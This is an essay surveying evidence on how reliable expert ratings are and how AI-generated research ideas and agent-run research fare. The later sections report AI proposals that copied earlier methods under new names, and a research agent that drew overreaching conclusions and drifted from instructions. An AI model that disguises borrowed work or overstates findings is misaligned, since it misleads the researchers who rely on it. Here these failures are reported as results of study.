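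*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in computer science, physics, medicine and the social sciences. It ranks pairs of papers using one review of each, then checks whether a second review of each gives the same ranking. Excluding ties, the rankings agreed 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Grant proposals

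The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of medical research. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated its review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals. The reviewers did not agree on the quality of the proposals, either in their scores or in their written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, one reason was that reviewers differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses into a score, though each did so consistently.

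These proposals were all fairly good. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that the NIH had funded some immediately and the rest after revision. Reviewers would presumably have agreed more if the set had included some hopeless proposals. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders, a set not restricted to good proposals. Differences between the proposals accounted for 18% to 29% of the variation in scores from a single review, depending on the funder. Reviewers therefore agreed to some extent, but most of the variation came from something other than the proposal.

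In at least one apparent exception, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found high agreement among reviewers of a European Union grant scheme, and suggested that the generally high scores might partly explain it. If nearly every proposal scores between 85 and 95 out of 100, reviewers' scores will be close even if they can't tell which proposals are better. Hesselberg and colleagues saw this at one Norwegian funder, where reviewers' scores were closest together but a single review was least reliable.

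Discussion makes reviewers agree more with others on their panel, but does little to increase agreement between panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. Similarly, at NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 afterwards. To measure how far experts agree about an AI system's answer, evaluators should therefore collect scores before the experts talk to each other.

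### How many judges are enough?

The usual remedy for unreliable scores is to average several of them, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much this helps. Suppose that two reviewers' scores of the same items correlate at *r*. A share *r* of the variation in scores then comes from something the reviewers have in common, and the remaining 1 − *r* is particular to each reviewer. Averaging *k* scores leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by *k*, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is the common part's share of what is left:

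reliability = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

This is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of *k* reviewers. If *r* is 0.2, five reviewers give a reliability of 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and twenty give 4/4.8, or about 0.83. The formula also works backwards. If each NeurIPS committee in 2021 had three reviewers, the correlation of 0.575 between committees implies one of about 0.31 between individual reviewers.

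Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per proposal to reach it, but they used 3 to 5 on average. Adding reviewers also takes a lot of time. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years. Raising the number of reviews per paper from 3.1 to 3.9 would take about 50 more working years and, in their model, increase the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

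An evaluator with thirty AI-generated definitions and a budget for twenty experts could still get fairly reproducible scores. But the formula assumes the experts judge independently, so twenty people who had all read the same influential review would count as fewer than twenty independent experts.

### An irrelevant equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research look better. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people there held mathematics in too much awe. The participants were 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online labour market. Each saw two real abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. One of the two, chosen at random, had an extra sentence at the end that mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation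 from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract was about sequential effects.

Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the one without it, but the effect depended on what the participants had studied.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
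| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and sixteen medical graduates are too few to show much either way. Experience reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

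The participants were not expert referees. Most had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, and they earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Eriksson also notes that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between the groups. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a specialist would judge a paper after a day with it, though it may be better evidence about how a busy person judges an AI system's answer after skimming it. The equation in the experiment was also unusually easy to catch because it had nothing to do with the topic, whereas the formula for understanding in the previous section uses words that belong to the subject.

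In 1996 the editors of *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, published a deliberately nonsensical article about quantum gravity by the physicist Alan Sokal. Eriksson concludes that experienced readers do not necessarily object to a text that makes no sense. That was true of these editors, but they did not send the article to outside referees, so no physicist checked it. We also can't infer from one acceptance how often such articles succeed, or whether the editors would have accepted the same text from someone who wasn't a physicist.

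Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who presented science programmes on French television, earned doctorates and published several papers about the beginning of the universe in physics journals. In 2002 physicists began to ask whether the papers were a hoax. The brothers insisted that their work was serious, but the editors of one journal, *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, conceded that the paper it had published did not meet its standards. So specialist referees in a highly mathematical field can also approve work that their colleagues consider meaningless. Like Sokal's hoax, the Bogdanov affair is poor evidence of how often this happens. It is also less clear-cut, because Sokal admitted that his article was nonsense, while the case against the Bogdanovs rests on the judgment of other physicists.

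### Why more judges do not remove a shared error

Averaging reduces errors that differ between reviewers (*noise*), but not an error that they all make, such as being impressed by equations (a *shared bias*). Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, use the standard way of combining the two:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

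Suppose every reader scores an abstract 6.6 points too high if it contains an equation, and each reader also makes individual errors with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 20 points. For one reader, the mean squared error is 20² + 6.6², or about 444. Averaging 100 readers cuts the first term from 400 to 4 but leaves the second at about 44. Even with a million readers, the average score would still be about 6.6 points too high.

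Measures of agreement don't reveal the problem, because the Spearman–Brown formula counts everything judges have in common as quality. Suppose the members' scores correlate at 0.2 on each of two imaginary panels. On the first, the judges share only their response to quality. On the second, half of the shared variance comes from a liking for equations, which is unrelated to quality. The last two columns show how well each panel's average score correlates with true quality.

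| Judges | Reliability on either panel | First panel: correlation with quality | Second panel: correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

An evaluator could not tell from the scores alone which panel had produced them. Real biases of this sort are easy to find, including scientists' preference for ideas like their own. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment at a 2017 conference in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers of the same papers who couldn't. An evaluator can detect such a bias by changing the irrelevant feature and checking whether the scores change, as Eriksson did. For an AI system's answer, the evaluator could give some judges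 the original and others a version in plain words with the same content.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would make perfectly consistent but wrong decisions if both accepted the papers with the most references. Committees of language models, which *APRES* (2026) found to be more consistent than human ones, could be wrong in the same way.

Steps that increase agreement between reviewers can make decisions worse. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers discussed the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes in the scores without adding any new information about the papers. Agreement also rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Actual replies from authors may correct a reviewer's mistake, but we can't tell from the scores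 how often they do.

Shared checklists involve the same trade-off. Liu and colleagues built checklists from reviewers' past criticisms so that every reviewer would consider the same points. In reviews simulated with language models, the checklists reduced the error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% on papers from NeurIPS 2021 and by 21% on papers from ICLR 2022. But this error is the distance from the average judgment that all eligible reviewers would give without a checklist, so it would not include a bias they all shared, such as overrating equations.

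### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied how firefighters and other experts make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what is going on or what will happen, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

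Nurses who care for newborns can sometimes recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it, and they soon find out whether they were right. Experts on world politics don't get such quick feedback. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, their long-term forecasts were no better than those of non-experts who read newspapers.

Experts are poorly placed to judge conceptual work because nobody knows which features of a new definition reliably predict that it will clarify a question, and an expert who misjudges a definition may never find out. Most of the feedback is other people's opinions, which may contain the same mistake.

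Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Something similar could happen when a respected philosopher praises a framework. Colleagues adopt it because of the praise, and their citations then look like evidence that the philosopher judged it well.

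Confidence in a judgment can't replace feedback on whether it is correct. Kahneman and Klein note that people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and redundant. An AI system can easily produce ten pages of definitions that are consistent because they all restate the same assumption.

Expertise also varies between tasks within a job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A philosopher who claims that an argument is invalid may hear a convincing reply within minutes, but one who predicts that a framework will be fruitful could wait decades to find out, so it makes sense to trust the first judgment more. These conditions concern intuition, but reviewers can also write out their reasons for other people to check.

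It is unclear whether judges in the humanities agree with each other less than judges in the sciences do. Hesselberg and colleagues found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and natural science, but the difference was modest and came almost entirely from one funder. An earlier Austrian study, which used a different measure, found that judgments were most reliable in the humanities.

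### What reviewers do better

Reviewers seem better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 submissions. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Citations are a crude measure of influence, and accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation.

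Grant reviews show a similar pattern. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the best. The paper notes that the scale explains part of this gap, because "unfundable" covered a much wider range of scores.

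Some of the agreement about bad papers also arises because most papers are rejected. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one of two committees rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with about 23% if decisions had been random.

The better argument for relying on experts to find failures is that one sound objection can be enough to show that a piece of research fails. If four reviewers like a proof and the fifth finds a mistake, the average score is misleading and the fifth reviewer is right. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort the criticisms of accepted papers from the 2021 experiment. Only about a third of one committee's criticisms also came up in the other committee, and 81% of the distinct issues came from only one reviewer each. More reviewers would therefore have found more problems and produced a steadier average.

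Reviewers also raise objections that are wrong. The model classified 18% of the criticisms that were concrete enough to check as clearly refuted by the paper itself, although authors may have fixed some of those problems before the final version. An evaluator can ask experts for specific objections, such as a case that a definition gets wrong, and have someone else verify each one. People who rate individual critiques in this way have also agreed with each other much more than reviewers of whole papers have.

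Reviewers sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. After adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in NeurIPS scores to opinions that the other reviewers did not share. They suggest that this is partly because reviewers weigh qualities such as originality and rigour differently. At the Norwegian funders, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than others, perhaps because they knew of more issues on which informed people differ. If one philosopher gives a definition of fairness 9 out of 10 for its precision, and another gives it 3 because it ignores what people deserve, an average of 6 represents neither view. Reporting both scores and the reasons for them would be more useful.

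Variation between judges also gives unusual work more than one chance. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences. One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. If every committee overlooked the same kinds of work, a paper like that might have been rejected everywhere.

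Fields can also correct their mistakes later, but not automatically. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that reviewers inevitably let some faulty papers through, and that researchers need an official, respected place to publish refutations. Conceptual work can be refuted too. Hempel showed in 1945 that some plausible principles about confirmation led to absurd results, and within five years Carnap had explained why. But Hempel could do this only because the principles were definite enough to have consequences. An empty formalization has no consequences to refute, so it may escape this kind of correction indefinitely.

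## How good are AI-generated research ideas, and do the ratings hold up?

Judging a research proposal is a little like judging conceptual work, because there are no results yet and experts have only the text to go on. AI researchers call the proposing stage *ideation*. Most early evaluations of AI ideation relied on a few human reviewers or an LLM judge. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) instead recruited more than 100 experts to write and review proposals.

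### Rating ideas on paper

Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) each wrote a proposal for a new way to prompt language models, on one of seven topics such as coding, mathematics or social bias. They competed with an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each topic, the system retrieved relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues took 49 of the system's top-ranked ideas, and Si picked a second set of 49 by hand from the same pool.

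An LLM then rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI ideas by their prose, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI system's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. But it was less than half the standard deviation of individual scores, so many human ideas scored higher than many AI ones. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both differences.

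The experiment compared fairly typical human ideas with the ones that the AI system ranked highest. Thirty-seven of the experts thought of their idea during the ten days they had for the task, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI system selected its ideas from thousands, although only about 200 of every 4,000 were distinct.

The reviewers also agreed only slightly more often than chance. When one half of the reviewers sorted ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, agreement on full papers at NeurIPS in 2021 was 66.0%. With so many reviews, an average difference between two groups of ideas can still be real, but the score of any single idea is unreliable. Overall scores correlated strongly with scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely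 with scores for feasibility (0.10).

### Carrying the ideas out

To test whether the ratings predicted the quality of the finished work, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a randomly assigned idea, which gave 19 projects based on human ideas and 24 based on AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of about 103 hours each and produced code and a short paper. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 reviews of the projects, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

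| Average score (1–10) | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The overall score, for example, fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. Harsher reviewing of finished papers wouldn't explain this gap alone, because it should have lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount. Careless execution doesn't seem to be the reason either, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

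Luck may explain part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas started with an average expected effectiveness score of 6.00, about half a point above the average for either full set of AI ideas, so this draw happened to include some that the first reviewers had overrated. But their effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, far more than half a point.

After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Some were significant when they counted every review separately, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general. The experiment therefore shows that the early ratings overstated the quality of the AI ideas, and leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

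Much of the change came from the information reviewers had. In the first round, many assumed the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". In the second round they had the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing requirements and poorly chosen measurements that hardly anyone had mentioned before.

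The AI system was also worse at planning projects that people could finish in three months. It tended to propose large studies with native speakers or other experts, which impressed the first reviewers. In six of the AI projects, and none of the human ones, the researchers replaced such a study with automatic scoring to save time and money. The gap remained when those six projects were left out.

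For most scores, ratings before and after execution correlated only weakly. Among AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so proposals rated more exciting beforehand tended to receive lower excitement ratings afterwards. Both experiments used ideas from one 2024 model in one narrow field, so they are better evidence of how ratings mislead than of what current models can do.

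### Looking for the sources

A reviewer can also overrate an idea's novelty by not recognising its source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the originals. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals from a slightly reduced version of Si and colleagues' system, four were the AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers.

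The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier works. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. The source authors confirmed the overlap in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if it includes documents whose source authors Gupta and Pruthi could not reach. The experts rated only two documents completely original.

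One confirmed case was a published example from the 2024 study, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" for estimating how unsure a language model is of its answers. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper part by part. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is linked. The 2024 reviewers missed the match, apparently because the unfamiliar term made an old method look new.

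Automatic checks missed many copied proposals. The proposal system already had a filter that searched for similar papers, but it discarded only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested this kind of filter on 480 proposals they made by disguising known papers. It caught 51% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% with GPT-4o. When the models received the source paper along with the proposal, both recognised about 89% of the copies, so the main difficulty was finding the right paper. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies they ran through it.

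People who expect plagiarism may overestimate it. In four cases, the supposed source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. A bigger weakness is that Gupta and Pruthi did not ask experts to search for the sources of human proposals in the same way, so we can't tell whether the AI system borrowed more than people do. Human proposals overlap with earlier work too, and in 80 of the 298 reviews in the 2024 study, reviewers linked to existing papers as a reason to doubt an idea's novelty. But Gupta and Pruthi's result still undermines the 2024 novelty scores, because those depended on which papers the reviewers happened to remember.

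### What scientists want to pursue

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* covers a much wider range than prompting research, with hypotheses in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Honglin Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints (papers shared online, usually before peer review) posted after 2023. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each paper's hypotheses and, separately, the puzzle and background that had led to them. After discarding any puzzle or background that was too similar to the paper's hypothesis, they gave the rest to 26 models from eight companies, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1. Each model had to propose as many hypotheses as the paper had.

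Bao and colleagues then invited 112,101 of the papers' authors to judge five AI hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper. Few people know a puzzle better than someone who has just published on it, but these scientists had also already chosen an answer. Only 6,749 (about 6%) took part, though they resembled the others in age, productivity and citations. Of these, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, each covering the hypothesis's novelty, the feasibility of testing it, its probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue it in a future paper.

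The scientists preferred safe hypotheses. A one-point increase in the probability rating was associated with about two and a half times as large an increase in willingness as a one-point increase in the novelty rating. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues adjusted for the other ratings. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, an increase of 0.1 was associated with about the same increase in willingness as one more point for feasibility. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true.

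Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, found something similar with SciMuse, a system that suggests personalised research projects. It combines an LLM with a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and their connections drawn from 58 million papers. Each project was a possible collaboration between the person rating it and another researcher in Germany's Max Planck Society. The raters, 110 research group leaders, scored 4,451 ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). They found ideas less interesting the further the other researcher's field was from their own. Gu and Krenn point out that the raters may have disliked interdisciplinary projects or simply preferred their own subject.

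The average rating was 2.40, and the most common was 1. About a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5, which is useful to somebody who can skim fifty ideas and ignore most. The knowledge graph didn't help. Ideas that the LLM based only on the titles of the researchers' papers averaged 2.41, compared with 2.45 when the system also supplied a random pair of concepts from the graph and 2.35 when it chose pairs it predicted would be highly cited.

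These scores are low, but people might not have done better. In a small comparison, seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas for six of the group leaders, using the same kind of information as the models. The group leaders, who didn't know the source, gave average ratings of 2.47 to the students' ideas, 2.50 to GPT-4's and 2.58 to those from GPT-5.2, a newer model. The differences were not significant. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so this was a weak test of what people can do, but it suggests that group leaders are hard to interest in other people's projects.

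In Bao and colleagues' survey, senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though both groups rated the hypotheses' novelty, feasibility and probability about the same. The effect was small, with willingness differing by about 0.16 points on a nine-point scale between the least and most cited scientists in a field. In a further analysis by field, the difference was about 0.5 points in social science and 0.06 to 0.12 elsewhere. Senior scientists may have less need of new projects, or may dislike getting them from a machine. Everyone knew that the hypotheses were AI-generated, so the survey can't separate opinions of the ideas from opinions of AI.

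The social science hypotheses also got the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models struggle in fields where several approaches compete. But they have not established that social scientists use the rating scale in the same way as biologists, so social scientists may have rated equally good hypotheses more harshly.

### What the models leave out

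A null hypothesis is a claim that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular supplement does not improve memory. Scientists rarely propose one, but Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models did so significantly less often than the scientists who wrote the papers. Such hypotheses are valuable because they rule something out, and a result that contradicts a common expectation can save other people years of work.

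The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the authors may have had preliminary data that pointed to a null result. But the gap remained when Bao and colleagues gave models more information, and when they used systems that could search the web. The team suspects that models learned the habit from published papers, since journals tend to prefer positive findings.

In a separate analysis, Bao and colleagues examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They can't tell whether AI caused the rise, but AI editing alone probably didn't, because the share of null statements stayed the same when they had an LLM polish 100,000 older abstracts.

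Models can also leave things out by repeating the same idea, as Si and colleagues' system did. Among Bao and colleagues' 26 models, those that answered directly tended to propose similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, varied about as much as the human authors. The two results are compatible because Si and colleagues asked one model for thousands of ideas, while Bao and colleagues compared single responses from many models. A researcher who keeps asking the same assistant for more ideas is closer to the situation Si and colleagues tested.

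Rating ideas one at a time can't reveal this repetition, since fifty copies of a good idea would all get good scores. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole range of ideas that LLMs generate with the range in published papers.

### Predicting the experts' ratings

If a model could predict which ideas experts would like, researchers could use it to sort thousands of proposals. General-purpose LLM judges have not been very good at this. In the 2024 study, the best one agreed with human reviewers 53.3% of the time on whether ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with each other. Bao and colleagues found no correlation above 0.35 between LLM judges' ratings and the scientists' ratings, even with a judge that searched the web. The judges scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of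 the scale and rated AI hypotheses as much more novel than the authors' own. Researchers have since run controlled tests of whether LLM judges can recognize novelty, using ideas already known to be new or not.

LLM judges do somewhat better when they compare two ideas directly. GPT-4o compared pairs of SciMuse ideas to predict which one a group leader would find more interesting. Its final ranking placed an idea that a group leader had rated 4 or 5 above a lower-rated one about 67% of the time. In Bao and colleagues' tests, direct comparisons were correct 53% to 61% of the time, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. But the judges sometimes changed their answer when the question was reworded.

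Bao and colleagues got better results by training a *reward model*, which learns to score text as people would. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and showed it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model gives each hypothesis a score *s*, and the training assumes that

P(the scientist prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A's score is higher by 1. Training adjusts the scores so that the hypotheses scientists preferred score higher, by a wider margin when the ratings were further apart.

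The biology version predicted the preferred hypothesis in held-out pairs 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science version reached 64%, 62% and 67%. The best existing reward model was close to chance on all three. So scientists' preferences are regular enough for a small model to learn some of them from a few thousand people.

Bao and colleagues also note that their models beat the 61% agreement between human reviewers, but the two figures measure different things. The reviewers were separate people judging finished conference papers, while the models had to predict one scientist's ratings of five hypotheses that the team had picked to be as different as possible. Even a model that perfectly predicted what scientists like would reproduce their preference for safe and familiar ideas.

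### Which findings apply to conceptual questions?

These studies left out nearly all conceptual work. Si and colleagues excluded position papers, surveys and analysis papers because they considered such papers very subjective to evaluate. Bao and colleagues dropped every paper in which o3-mini found no hypothesis, reasoning that it was probably theoretical or a survey. Nearly all the SciMuse raters were natural scientists. A result from these studies therefore applies to conceptual questions only if its causes would also be present there.

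Conceptual work probably also has a gap between how good an idea seems at first and how well it holds up in use. The rough counterpart to executing an idea is applying a definition to new cases. For example, the definition of honesty proposed for Alice's ballot forbids supporting a candidate without also supporting everyone the voter likes better. In an ordinary election, where each person has one vote, this makes it dishonest to vote for somebody who might win instead of a hopeless favourite. Some researchers would accept that result and others would take it as a reason to change the definition, but either group could easily have missed it when they first read the definition.

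This exercise is a much weaker test than an experiment, because someone who likes the definition can keep defending it. A disappointing conceptual idea might therefore keep its high rating indefinitely. There is also no reason to expect the 2025 experiment's numbers to apply to definitions, so we can't infer from them how much the rating of a typical AI-generated definition falls when people try to use it, or whether it falls more than the rating of a human one.

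Unacknowledged borrowing is likely to be at least as hard to catch in conceptual work. That work consists mostly of words, so new vocabulary can hide an old distinction, and the original may be in another discipline under another name. Asking experts to look for sources makes sense here too. But an old distinction can still help a researcher who doesn't know it, so a match with earlier work counts against the assistant's originality more than its usefulness.

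Scientists' preference for ideas like their own could do more damage on conceptual questions, since no later experiment would show that they had passed over a better idea. In a field with rival schools, such as optics before Newton, an idea's score might depend mainly on the judge's school. The low ratings in social science are consistent with this concern, but they are weak evidence for it because judges in different fields may use different standards.

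Other results don't clearly apply to problems that lack established methods. Bao and colleagues' feasibility rating is about whether someone could design an experiment, and it makes little sense to ask how likely a definition of fairness is to be true. The scarcity of null hypotheses doesn't transfer directly either. The nearest equivalent would be an assistant that rarely tells researchers that their question is confused or that a distinction they propose makes no difference. That seems quite possible, given how readily models agree with users, but someone would have to test it separately.

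The reward model is the least likely to transfer. When Bao and colleagues trained a version only on novelty ratings, it did slightly worse than chance at predicting feasibility ratings of the same kind of hypothesis. A model that can't generalise from novelty to feasibility is unlikely to recognise a distinction that clears up a philosophical confusion. Somebody could train a new one on philosophers' ratings, but it would learn whatever those ratings had in common, including any undue preference for equations.

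## What happens when AI agents carry out open-ended research themselves?

When Si and colleagues tested AI-generated ideas, people ran the experiments. AI *agents*, which are language models that can run programs, search the web and keep working for days, can now run the experiments too and write a paper about the results. If the agent's task is to improve a measured quantity, a program can score the result. Open-ended research also involves choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question and noticing when an approach has failed, so evaluators need some other way to grade it.

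### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The original paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

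The team tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers, or weights. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and loses accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The task there was to design an alarm that detects a real loss of accuracy without access to the correct answers.

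The authors wrote their questions without hinting at promising approaches. In both cases the agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a *scaffold* (software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions). It had five days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional computing credits and open access to the web. It could also ask a separate copy of the model and three outside AI tools to review its drafts. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline to six days and ask for a more readable rewrite.

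| Authors' scores | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The researchers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

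The problems began when those hypotheses failed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, after testing them mostly on artificial data. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

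Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures: poor judgment about what makes research good enough to publish, uncreative responses to problems in the research design, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. For example, a separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts and never accepted one, raising many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents finished with about 60% of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

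Some of the mistakes in the personas paper were conceptual. David Africa, its reviewer, objected that the traits looked hand-picked and that one measure might be circular. The agent's own reviewer asked how counting words from a fixed list could measure verbosity rather than topic. As with the invented formula for understanding, the paper did not establish that its quantities measured what they were named after.

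To check whether the model or scaffold had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This agent found a dataset with real changes, an improvement on the artificial ones, but it made no new contribution. It used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, so it had little left for testing its best candidate or writing the paper.

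### Can authors grade their rivals fairly?

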